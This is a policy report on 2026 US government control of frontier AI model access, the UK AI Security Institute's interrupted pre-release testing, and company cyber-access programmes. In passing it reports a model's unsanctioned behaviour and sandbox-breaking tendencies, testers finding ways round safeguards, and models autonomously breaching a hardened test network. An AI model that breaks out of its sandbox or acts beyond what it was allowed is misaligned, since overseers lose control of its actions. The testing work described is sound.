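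Anthropic restored access to Mythos less evenly. By 30 June it had restored access for a set of American organisations and was still coordinating with the government about its other Glasswing partners, in the US and abroad. The next day it announced that access to both models was restored, but did not mention the foreign partners. The licence requirement had ended by then, so the government's influence over who could use Mythos abroad no longer depended on that requirement.

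### OpenAI's limited launch

In the same week, the White House's science and technology office and its National Cyber Director's office asked OpenAI to offer its next model, GPT-5.6, only to partners the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it opened GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies.

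OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that the government was approving access "customer by customer", according to Quartz (2026). The company planned a broad release within weeks and said publicly that it did not want the arrangement to become normal. In a blog post that Cybersecurity Dive quoted, it complained that the process kept the best tools from people who needed them, including cyber defenders and "global partners".

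Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI described its restriction as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's. That is legally correct, but OpenAI agreed to it two weeks after the government had forced a competitor to withdraw its two best models, and people at the company very likely had that in mind. The results were also similar, since on 26 June the government was choosing who could use both companies' newest models, through a licence requirement for Anthropic and a request to OpenAI. In mid-July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) still described the administration as dictating which companies could use them.

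### The August framework

President Trump had ordered a more regular process before any of this happened. His executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave several agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a company can ask whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, using classified tests of the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks.

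A covered model then goes to the government for up to 30 days, next to selected "trusted partners", and finally to the public. Under the order, the 30-day period comes before the release to trusted partners, so ordinary users could wait longer, although news reports often describe it as the period before public release. An earlier draft gave the government 90 days, and companies pressed for 14, according to The Record.

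The order also contains a disclaimer that nothing in this part of it authorises compulsory licensing of new models. Ten days later, the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement on Anthropic under a different law. The requirement does not formally conflict with the disclaimer, but any company considering staying out of the voluntary framework can now see that the government could impose a licence requirement on it by other legal means.

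The administration finished the framework at the start of August and went through it with companies at the White House on 4 August. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that the administration did not plan to publish the document, and CBS News reported on 10 September that it still had not. Much of what outsiders know comes from people briefed on the meetings. They told Axios for *Scoop* (2026) that the framework covers only closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either term. During the review, the government must keep the model in a secure environment, limit which employees can use it and log their access. Officials from several parts of the administration take part in each review.

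The framework does not restrict open-weight models. This makes some sense, since a government cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded, but it limits what the rest of the framework can achieve. If Chinese developers release open-weight models close to the American frontier, as American officials fear, a foreign user who cannot get the newest American model can download a slightly weaker one. The framework would then only delay access to the abilities, perhaps by a few months, giving defenders some time to repair their systems.

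### Who the trusted partners are

The administration has not named the trusted partners. In September The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* described membership as possibly among the most sought-after in corporate America. The AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among the companies that would learn the framework's details, but companies that take part in the reviews do not necessarily receive other companies' models early. The best guide to the partners is the two June lists of approved organisations, with over 100 for Mythos and about 20 for GPT-5.6. Anthropic described those on its list as American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. It is unclear whether the framework kept those lists or started again.

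It is also unclear which office decides. The executive order lets developers "collaborate with the Federal Government" to select partners, without specifying which office. In June the Commerce Department signed Anthropic's list, while two White House offices dealt with OpenAI. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director was also behind the September request to withhold new models from British testers. That office is probably the best place for a foreign government to ask first.

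The executive order does not bar foreign organisations, but its stated purposes are domestic. It asks agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. Axios could not establish in August whether any foreign government would qualify as a partner. When Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, the company made clear that nobody outside the United States had access to it, according to a letter from the director of Britain's AI Security Institute quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. The letter does not establish whether the government required this or Anthropic chose it.

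Later announcements did not settle the matter. At the end of September Trump said that several companies had signed a voluntary accord providing for internal and external reviews of their work. WKNO's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026) reports that in October he put Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force". Trump said the force would coordinate the government's dealings with groups ranging from AI companies to religious organisations, but he did not list allied governments among them.

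### The case for control and the case against

The administration's main argument is that these models have become weapons as well as products. CIA director John Ratcliffe compared the most advanced ones to nuclear weapons. A senior official told Politico that the White House wanted to review new models and secure American systems before sharing the models with partners, and that this had been its policy for every new frontier model. Getting a model first has a security benefit, because a model that can find flaws for defenders can also find them for attackers, and whoever has it early has time to fix them. Secrecy can be defended on similar grounds, because hostile governments would learn from a published test of cyberattack skills which abilities the United States worries about most.

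More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some at Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter in June asking the government to lift the restrictions on Anthropic. Axios reported that the shutdown had weakened the defences of allies who had been using the models. The country that goes first gets the benefit, while allies running the same software have to wait until someone else decides to make and share repairs.

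The complaint about predictability is stronger, partly because Anthropic accepts much of the government's position. The company wants the government to be able to block unsafe models, but through a legal process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. Rozenshtein likewise argued that if Washington wants to switch frontier models on and off, Congress should write the standards. The August framework did not provide standards that outsiders can examine. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, objected that nobody outside the process knows who the evaluators are or what criteria they apply, so independent researchers cannot check the results. In October, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) made a related argument for relying on verifiable evidence rather than trust in institutions.

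Some critics suspected that the June directive was also meant to punish Anthropic. The company had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had blacklisted it. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the directive. The government's request to OpenAI two weeks later weakens this theory, since OpenAI had no such dispute, but does not rule it out. Either timing or bad relations could explain why Anthropic faced a threat of prosecution after its launch while OpenAI received a request before its launch.

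The lack of warning matters more to foreign users than the motive. A bank in Frankfurt or Nairobi that had built Fable into its systems would have lost access on a Friday night because of a dispute that didn't involve it, and regained access 18 days later without any say in the terms. Some European lawmakers called the US government's power to cut off access a "kill switch", and the government has kept the right to use it again.

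### The US centre's place in the system

The Commerce Department's testing centre would be the natural body to make such decisions, and in May 2026 it seemed to be moving towards that role. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let it test their models before release, and OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated their 2024 agreements. The centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. Developers often give the centre versions with reduced safeguards or none, so that testers can see what a model can do without having to bypass its safeguards first. NewsGhana's *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch* reported that specialists from other agencies can join the tests through a joint taskforce. No foreign institute is known to have agreements with all five companies.

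The centre has little formal power. Congress has never made it permanent in law, and the agreements are voluntary. The June executive order does not name it. The order lets the head of the NSA decide which models are covered and gives the Commerce Department only a consulting role, through the director of NIST, the centre's parent institute. The centre plays some part in the framework's testing, but the public text gives it no say over who gets a model.

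When Lutnick turned the AI Safety Institute into CAISI in June 2025, its core role stayed more or less the same. FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* noted at the time that it would focus on cyberattacks and on biological and chemical weapons. According to MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches 'Safety' in AISI Rebrand*, CAISI was also to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies" by foreign governments. A foreign institute that shares its findings with CAISI is therefore dealing with a scientific partner that also has orders to resist some of the rules those findings might support.

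The centre has also struggled to keep a director. In April 2026 the administration removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, four days into the job. White House officials were concerned about his ties to Anthropic, although he had given up his shares in the company to take the post. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since. During this time the centre stopped publishing its reports on how AI systems performed. In August, Congress began asking why, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, which had found no explanation by November.

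Control has moved towards the White House. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* carried a report in October that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. They would answer to Michael Kratsios, head of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, whose offices had made the request to OpenAI. About six months earlier, Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre. In November, two former officials told AP that the administration had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office.

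A White House official gave coordination problems with the Commerce Department as the reason. That is plausible, because in June the commerce secretary forced the withdrawal of a model whose safeguards the department's own testers rated highly. Supporters of the change told AP that it could bring the centre more influence and money. Critics fear that political staff will soften or suppress findings that embarrass the industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, said that treating model safety as a matter for intelligence and defence officials pushes aside consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

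There is no public evidence that anyone has altered a finding, but outsiders would be unlikely to notice now that the centre no longer publishes its reports. This also hurts other countries, whose institutes could use the published results without being on anyone's access list.

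## The UK AI Security Institute and its interrupted access

Britain's AISI has tested more American models before release than any other foreign government body is known to have done, but it has no legal right to access them. In September 2026 it did not get to test one of the most capable models before release, and the White House reportedly asked two companies to hold back others until American agencies had tested them. On 12 October the British government said AISI would keep its early access.

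### Voluntary from the start

Britain launched the institute around the time of the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023 to test new AI before and after release, an MP recalled in a Commons debate carried by Westminster Brief. Leading developers agreed to give it early access, and their agreements with it were still voluntary in October 2026, according to The Indian Express.

In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said that the voluntary agreements would become mandatory and that he was confident President Trump would not object, according to Transformer's *The AI Security era has begun*. But when an MP asked that July whether AISI would get statutory powers, the minister Feryal Clark replied in *AI Security Institute* (2025) that existing regulators were best placed to oversee most AI systems, at the point of use. When a peer asked in June 2026 for a power to delay or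 prevent dangerous launches, the government again pointed to sector regulators.

Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, defended the voluntary approach to MPs on 8 July, in the Business and Trade Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026). He said that, as far as he knew, no country outside the United States got models early because of a law. He also said Britain was the only country outside the United States to get closed models early from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, which he credited to the institute's technical ability. But he called this access a "very tenuous ability".

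### The testing record

These are the main cases of 2026:

| Model | Release | Did AISI test it first? | Who has said so |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | April, restricted | Yes, in an early version | British government |
| GPT-5.5 | By May | Yes, but reportedly not its final configuration | Narayan and an MP |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 9 June, Mythos restricted | Yes, in a short testing window | British government and an MP |
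| GPT-6 Astra | By September | Yes | AISI's director |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 1 September, restricted | No | AISI's director |
| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | 22 September | Not established | Nobody on the record |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Not established | Tests under way on 12 October | Narayan |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | Yes | OpenAI |

Early tests have helped both the companies and the British state. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities through these tests. AISI also shares what it learns with the security agencies and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises British organisations on cyberattacks. In April the government cited AISI's test of Mythos Preview in its *Open letter to businesses on AI cyber threats* (2026), about a week after Anthropic announced the model.

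But that first test understated the model's capabilities. AISI later found a substantial gap between the early version it had tested and the final one, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's May 2026 commentary, *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance*. Developers keep improving a model while outsiders test it, so an early result may describe a weaker system than the one people use.

AISI had less time with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Charlie Maynard, an MP on the committee, told Narayan that the institute had produced only interim results on the two models because the testing window was compressed. He also said it had been unable to verify whether GPT-5.5's final configuration was effective. Narayan disputed the suggestion that AISI had not evaluated the models and offered the committee more detail. Both could be right, since testers can find many weaknesses in a model and still run out of time to check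 the fixes. Under a voluntary agreement, the developer decides how much time testers get.

The developer also decides what to do about the results. In a Lords debate on 16 June, published in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a minister said AISI was one of a handful of organisations to receive Mythos and Fable before release. A peer replied that AISI had found ways round the safeguards, including some that could yield instructions for producing dangerous substances, and that Anthropic had released the models anyway. The minister did not dispute this. It is unclear from the exchange whether Anthropic had fixed those weaknesses first, but AISI could not have made it delay the release. Narayan conceded this to MPs three weeks later, and added that Britain could not stop capable Chinese models either.

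### The model AISI did not get

Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic launched on 1 September, was the first of the company's models that AISI had not tested before release, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, confirmed that month in a letter to Liam Byrne, chair of the Business and Trade Committee, that Anthropic had excluded every foreign organisation. He added that AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. According to Mint, he also wrote that AISI's relationships let it test "a range of models that represent industry-wide capability jumps". This was a smaller claim than Narayan's in July that AISI had evaluated all the core recent models from the three companies. Byrne had already complained separately on 7 September, in a letter titled *Business and Trade Committee meeting* (2026), that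 AISI had taken almost two months to answer the committee's request for a meeting.

Nobody has publicly explained the exclusion. Unnamed British officials told the Financial Times that they feared a "wider protectionist shift" among American companies. Anthropic said in its announcement that it was coordinating with the US government to extend access to more domestic and international partners (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*), which suggests that Washington was involved. Retaliation for AISI's recent account of unsanctioned behaviour by Mythos 5 is an unlikely motive, because every organisation outside the United States was shut out.

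### The September request

On 24 September, Politico broke the story of the White House's request to OpenAI and Anthropic. Its sources were an unnamed senior administration official and an unnamed person familiar with the matter, according to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*. The next day, an unnamed British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, whose report Business Standard carried.

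No one involved confirmed it on the record. OpenAI and Anthropic declined to comment, and the White House did not reply. The British government said only that AISI continued to work closely with the US government and both companies.

The senior official claimed that the White House had this policy for every new frontier model. If so, either AISI's test of GPT-6 Astra a few weeks earlier followed an American review, or the White House had not applied the policy consistently. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, had already pointed out in June that Trump's executive order put the US government ahead of its partners.

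The request to wait is milder than a ban, but it could still do a lot of damage to AISI's work. If the American review takes its full 30 days and the company then wants to launch quickly, AISI gets only the days left before launch, and it had already struggled with short windows when it did not have to wait. Narayan had assured MPs in July that Britain got "a first look at the models well before deployment", but under the September request it would have got access only after the American review.

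The news also came at a bad time for the prime minister, Andy Burnham, who had met Trump at the United Nations two days before. Burnham had used the trip to promote AISI as a leader in AI safety and to call for a single set of global standards, which Trump dismissed as a "globalist scheme". On the day they met, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. ITPro linked these models to the request but could not get either company to confirm the link.

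### The October reversal

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had reversed its position and that developers could again share models with AISI before release. Trump's representatives and the two companies did not immediately respond to questions about it, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026).

Narayan told Parliament the next day, in the written statement *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), that the government had worked with the companies and with Washington "to retain access" to the most powerful models before release. He said AISI was now evaluating the latest generation, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He also mentioned talks at the United Nations and a gathering of AI developers that King Charles had hosted at Dumfries House in Scotland.

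"Retain" is a careful word, because it implies that AISI never lost its access. The Indian Express noted that ministers had never confirmed any loss beyond Mythos 5.1. Officials speaking under their own names have established only that AISI did not get Mythos 5.1, that the government later negotiated over access with the companies and the US, and that AISI was testing a Google model by 12 October. The evidence for the request and its withdrawal comes from newspaper reports and unnamed officials. The reports are probably right, since ministers are unlikely to have spent weeks negotiating over access that nobody had threatened.

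AISI's test of Gemini could not show that OpenAI and Anthropic had started sharing again, because the September reports named those two companies and did not mention Google. The test did show that AISI could get a model that was not freely available. Google had said it would limit Gemini to vetted cybersecurity experts, according to LBC's *AI breach of UK cyber defences 'likely, if not inevitable', minister warns*.

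The length of the interruption is uncertain too. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put it at 17 days, the time between the Politico and Telegraph stories. The White House may have made its request well before Politico heard of it. AISI had been without at least one leading model for 40 days, counting from the launch of Mythos 5.1.

### What AISI has tested since

Clearer evidence came on 1 December, when AISI published results for two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI said that AISI had tested a version of the newer model before its November release, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. OpenAI, one of the two companies named in September, was therefore giving AISI models before release again, but neither this nor Narayan's statement shows whether Anthropic was too.

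The test used Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. The models started with a connection to the network but no login details, and had to take control of its research systems. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that both succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and $168 of computing, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. TRT Haber's figures of 5 hours 18 minutes and $50 probably describe the fastest run. AISI had planned to use the test for several months, and de Zoete said he had expected it to remain unbeaten for much longer.

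AISI attached many caveats to the results. No human defenders were watching the network, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. Peter Haigh of the NCSC said the results did not prove that AI could reliably break into any well-defended organisation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. He still urged organisations to strengthen their defences, because many real networks may be less secure than the simulated one.

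OpenAI had also let AISI test the models with their safeguards against cyberattacks disabled, which ordinary customers cannot do. Despite its early access, AISI did not publish its findings until about two weeks after GPT-6.2 Astra went on sale, though it had briefed the prime minister beforehand.

### Expertise, money and alliance

AISI's expertise probably explains why companies wanted it as a tester, but a change of mind in Washington is the likeliest cause of both the interruption to its access in autumn 2026 and the recovery. AISI had much the same staff, skills and budget on 12 October as on 31 August, yet in between it missed one model and reportedly came close to losing early access to others.

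The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that the government promised AISI another £120 million on 24 October. AISI had already regained access by then, so the money cannot have been the reason either.

An alliance with the United States is not enough to secure access. Canada and Australia belong to the same intelligence partnership as Britain, and neither is known to have comparable access. Britain seems to have needed both a tester that companies found useful and a government that the White House would listen to. It also needed a good deal of personal diplomacy, which most countries would find hard to copy. The Telegraph reported that Narayan had lobbied for the reversal, and according to NDTV Profit, Narayan credited the King's summit with helping to secure it.

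When reporters asked whether the result would last, Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", though he was very confident that AISI could test the latest models. The government has not published any terms that would stop the White House from making the same request again.

### Whether a law would help

In his speech of 12 October, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary". Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute objected in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that his plans contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers.

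Parliament could make a test by AISI a condition of selling a model in Britain. That would protect the institute if a company lost interest in cooperating, and it might secure the testing time that AISI lacked in June. It would have done little about Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic was not offering in Britain, and a British law could not overrule an American export control. But it would give American companies more reason to refuse a request like September's, because complying might delay their British launch.

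Cavanaugh and Camilleri would prefer AISI to depend less on early access. They suggest that it help build a British industry of AI testers and do more research on neglected problems, such as verifying developers' claims and tracing what AI agents do. AISI could also learn something from open-weight models, which anyone can download. It found that the leading ones match the cyberattack skills of closed models released four to seven months earlier. That lag is long because closed models improve quickly. OpenAI first opened GPT-5.6 to customers in late June, and by September it had released GPT-6 Astra, which solved the test that GPT-5.6 Sol failed at every attempt.

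## Company access programmes and the countries they reach

In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google reserved models with strong hacking skills for selected organisations. Anthropic's Project Glasswing, the best documented case, began in April with American partners, spread to more than 15 countries in June, and in October became part of a scheme that security teams could apply to join.

### Why Anthropic held Mythos back

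Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it did not plan to release the model to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mythos had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities within a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. Another was in FFmpeg, which many programs use to handle video, in a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million times without catching it. The model also combined several flaws in Linux to turn an ordinary user's access into full control of a machine.

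*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) describes how Mythos Preview finds software vulnerabilities. Given a program and a short instruction, the model reads the code, looks for possible flaws, tests them, and returns a report with a working exploit. Anthropic did not train it to do this. The ability came with better reasoning about code, so other developers could expect their own models to gain it too. At the time, Mythos Preview had a large lead. On ExploitBench, which the US centre uses to test whether models can write working exploits, it scored 57.2, against 40.7 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 38.1 for Anthropic's best public model.

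A report like that is as useful to a criminal as to the engineer who has to fix the flaw. Anthropic had no safeguard strong and precise enough to block criminals without also blocking engineers, and said in June that it knew of no other developer that had one. It also expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, and thought some might release them without safeguards. So it chose to give defenders a head start. That plan works only if the chosen organisations fix their flaws before rivals have comparable models, and if none of those organisations lets Anthropic's model leak.

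### Fifty partners, then two hundred

Anthropic named twelve launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia, Palo Alto Networks and itself. Mosk points out that all twelve are headquartered in the United States. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, but did not name them. IBM announced on 19 May that it had joined.

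The company promised up to $100 million in credits for using the model. Much of the credit went to some of the richest companies in the world, although the open-source foundations in the programme also received credits. Once the credits ran out, participants would pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of text) of input and $125 per million tokens of output. The company also gave $4 million to open-source security organisations, with $2.5 million going through the Linux Foundation and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation.

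On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced a second group of about 150 new organisations in more than 15 countries. Some came from industries that the first group had largely missed, such as power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware. Many were vendors whose code other organisations and governments rely on. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before using the model, so some probably started later than the announcement suggests.

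Anthropic looked for organisations whose code could cause catastrophic harm if successfully attacked. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Choosing by reach is a sensible way to ration a scarce tool, because one repair to a widely used program protects everyone who runs it, in any country, but it favours large international suppliers. A hospital group or water company that serves five million people would rarely qualify, even if an attack would hurt those people badly.

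### The countries in the second wave

Anthropic did not publish a list of the new partners. The Financial Times named 14 countries, citing a person familiar with the matter. ComplexDiscovery's *Glasswing widens* repeats the list as TechCrunch reported it.

| Region | Countries named | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Europe | Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, Netherlands, Spain, Sweden, Switzerland | 8 |
| East Asia | Japan, South Korea | 2 |
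| Oceania | Australia, New Zealand | 2 |
| North America | Canada | 1 |
| South Asia | India | 1 |
| Africa | None | 0 |
| Latin America | None | 0 |

Capital Brief, an Australian outlet, drew on the same Financial Times report but included Britain, which would make 15 countries, nine of them in Europe. With the United States the total is 16, which fits Anthropic's "more than 15". The list may therefore be complete, though Anthropic has not confirmed it.

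Eleven of the 14 countries on the list belong to the Network of safety institutes, directly or through the EU; India, New Zealand and Switzerland do not. Kenya and Singapore are in the Network but not on the list. Anthropic's threshold of 100 million people does not fully explain which countries are listed. Having a company whose software people use in other countries matters more than population. Brazil, Mexico, Nigeria, Ethiopia, Egypt and the Democratic Republic of the Congo each have more than 100 million inhabitants but are not listed, while New Zealand is listed with about five million.

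A country's place on the list may also mean very little, since one organisation is enough to put it there. Hindustan Times' *India joins global cyber elite as Anthropic expands ultra-powerful ‘Mythos’ AI* presents the expansion as India gaining access, but names no Indian participants. It lists the American companies Okta and Intercontinental Exchange, the South Korean companies Samsung, SK Hynix and SK Telecom, the financial networks Euroclear and Swift, NATO, and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA. Euroclear, Swift and NATO all have their headquarters in Belgium, which probably explains why a country of 12 million people is on the list. ENISA is based in Greece, which is not on the list.

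About two dozen of the roughly 200 partners across both waves are publicly known, so a country's absence from the public names does not prove that Anthropic excluded it. An African bank or a Brazilian power company could be among the rest. But Anthropic said in June that it intended to expand the programme's geographical reach "much further", so it evidently thought that reach was still too narrow.

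### The firms Anthropic bars

Anthropic's terms exclude firms controlled from China and Russia. The company does not offer its services in either country. Some firms had avoided this restriction by using subsidiaries elsewhere, until Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) closed that route in September, seven months before Glasswing. Since then the terms have barred any organisation that is more than 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies with headquarters in an unsupported region. A European company with a Chinese majority owner therefore cannot use any Claude model, including Mythos. The announcement names only China, but The Decoder reported that the rule also covers Russia, Iran and North Korea.

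Anthropic's main reason was that Chinese law can force a company to share data or cooperate with the intelligence services. It also feared that such companies would train competing models on Claude's answers. The first argument is stronger for Mythos than for an ordinary chatbot, because an intelligence service that could demand access to Mythos would get a supply of working exploits, and the company's promise to use it only for defence would offer little protection.

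The harm falls partly on people outside China and Russia. Huawei and Lenovo sell their products worldwide, and their customers depend on them to find flaws, which the companies must do with weaker tools. Mosk found that the early Glasswing firms more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, compared with the excluded firms.

### From invitation to application

The June export directive interrupted the programme ten days after its expansion, and each later version of Mythos reached foreign organisations on different terms.

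| Date in 2026 | Model | Who could use it | Known position outside the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Mythos Preview | 12 launch partners and over 40 others | None among the 12 |
| 2 June | Mythos Preview | About 150 more organisations, after security checks | More than 15 countries |
| 9 June | Mythos 5 | Some Glasswing partners | Suspended worldwide on 12 June |
| 26 June | Mythos 5 | Over 100 American organisations | No foreign organisations |
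| 21 August | Mythos 5 | Claude Enterprise customers, through a scanning product | No figures by country |
| 1 September | Mythos 5.1 | A set of American organisations | No foreign organisations |
| 6 October | Mythos 5.1 | Existing Glasswing members and approved applicants | No figures by country |
| November | Mythos 5.2 | Approved applicants, and Claude Enterprise customers through the scanning product | No figures by country |

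The August change gave customers Mythos 5's results without direct access to the model. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argued that the greatest danger comes from users who can instruct the model directly, because someone who receives only a suggested repair or a security alert cannot steer it into writing an attack. Anthropic therefore let Claude Enterprise customers run Mythos 5 inside Claude Security, which scans their own code and lists each flaw with its severity and a possible fix. The company also began working with security companies to build the model into their products, and offered $35 million in credits for securing open-source software.

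This is probably the most practical way to reach organisations in poorer countries, because they would need a supplier with access to Mythos rather than their own security researchers. However, Claude Security only scans code that the customer owns, so a hospital that buys its software still has to wait for the vendor.

Direct access narrowed again with Mythos 5.1, which was at first available only to American organisations. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) described the model's users as vetted partners in areas such as cybersecurity and life sciences.

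On 6 October Anthropic opened Mythos to applications by expanding its Cyber Verification Program, which had covered only its less restricted models. The program now has three tiers. Defense Access is for everyday security work, such as analysing malware and checking whether a reported flaw is real, and individuals can apply. Red Team Access is for teams that attack systems with the owner's permission, and covers up to 75 users per organisation. Specialized Access, the top tier, covers up to 25 people who test systems such as power grids, aircraft software and interbank transfers. Anthropic moved existing Glasswing members into the top tier without requiring them to reapply for current models, so its foreign partners should have regained access to the newest version of Mythos.

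The December text of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets a target of two days for decisions on Defense Access and two weeks for Red Team Access. It sets no target for Specialized Access because Anthropic reviews each application in depth with the US government. The rules do not mention any government involvement in the two lower tiers, so a bank in São Paulo could apparently get Mythos for defensive work on Anthropic's decision alone. Four months earlier, the Commerce Department had required a licence for every foreign user.

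Anthropic has not published which countries are eligible. In October, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) listed reasons the company might reject an organisation, including the legal environment where it operates and the risks that someone could divert the model to other uses or that a government could compel access. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve the military, intelligence agencies or police. These concerns are reasonable, but they are vague enough to exclude either a handful of countries or most of the world, and applicants cannot tell in advance which.

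The company seems to expect foreign applicants, since it accepts national identity cards and CHECK, a British government accreditation for security testers. But its requirements may favour richer countries. A firm applying for Red Team Access can show a recognised accreditation, membership of an international security forum, or recent public credit for finding a flaw. A smaller firm without any of these needs at least two testers with professional certificates, a year-old business registration, public information about its services, and evidence of recent work for clients. Good security firms in low-income countries may have trouble meeting even the requirements for smaller firms.

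Mythos 5.2 followed in November. It rediscovered 89.6 per cent of 1,829 known vulnerabilities in Anthropic's own test, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Security teams can apply for it through the same programme, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. Britain's AISI, METR and another evaluator, Frontier Design, tested the underlying model before its release. Anthropic had therefore resumed early access for AISI, which did not get to test Mythos 5.1.

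### OpenAI's and Google's programmes

OpenAI was taking applications from security teams months before Anthropic gave them access to Mythos. In May, OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) set out three levels of access. In its example, a user asks for code that exploits a published flaw. GPT-5.5 refuses ordinary users but writes the code for verified defenders so that they can test a repair. GPT-5.5-Cyber will also run the exploit against a live system, and OpenAI gave it only to a limited group responsible for critical infrastructure.

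OpenAI meant GPT-5.5-Cyber to be more willing to hack than GPT-5.5, but not much better at it. OpenAI was therefore restricting permission, while Anthropic at first restricted the capability itself. In May, a company in Lagos could use GPT-5.5 for ordinary defensive work, but it could not use any version of Mythos unless it was one of Anthropic's partners. The difference shrank in June, when Anthropic released Fable, which is Mythos with strong safeguards.

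OpenAI was also first to reach customers through security companies. Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) reported on 22 June that vetted vendors could use GPT-5.5 with reduced safeguards in their own products and services. Anthropic announced a similar plan two months later. The companies OpenAI has named are mostly American, such as Cisco, Intel and Cloudflare, but its partner page also quotes Check Point, which is based in Israel. The programme's reach depends on where these vendors sell.

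By the end of November OpenAI had renamed the tiers Daybreak Blue, for defensive work, and Daybreak Red, for simulated attacks and advanced research. Individuals can apply only for Blue, and governments have their own application form. GPT-6 Cyber, the newest specialised model, requires separate approval in addition to Red access. OpenAI considers an applicant's identity, intended use, risk and ability to strengthen the wider security ecosystem. The last criterion may favour large suppliers, much as Anthropic's 100 million threshold does. Buying other OpenAI products does not guarantee access. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic lists the eligible countries.

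Less is known about Google's arrangements. Google said in October that it would limit Gemini 4 Argon to vetted cybersecurity experts, but their identities and the countries they work in are not established. Google was also a Glasswing launch partner, which gave it early access to a competitor's restricted model.

### Private evaluators

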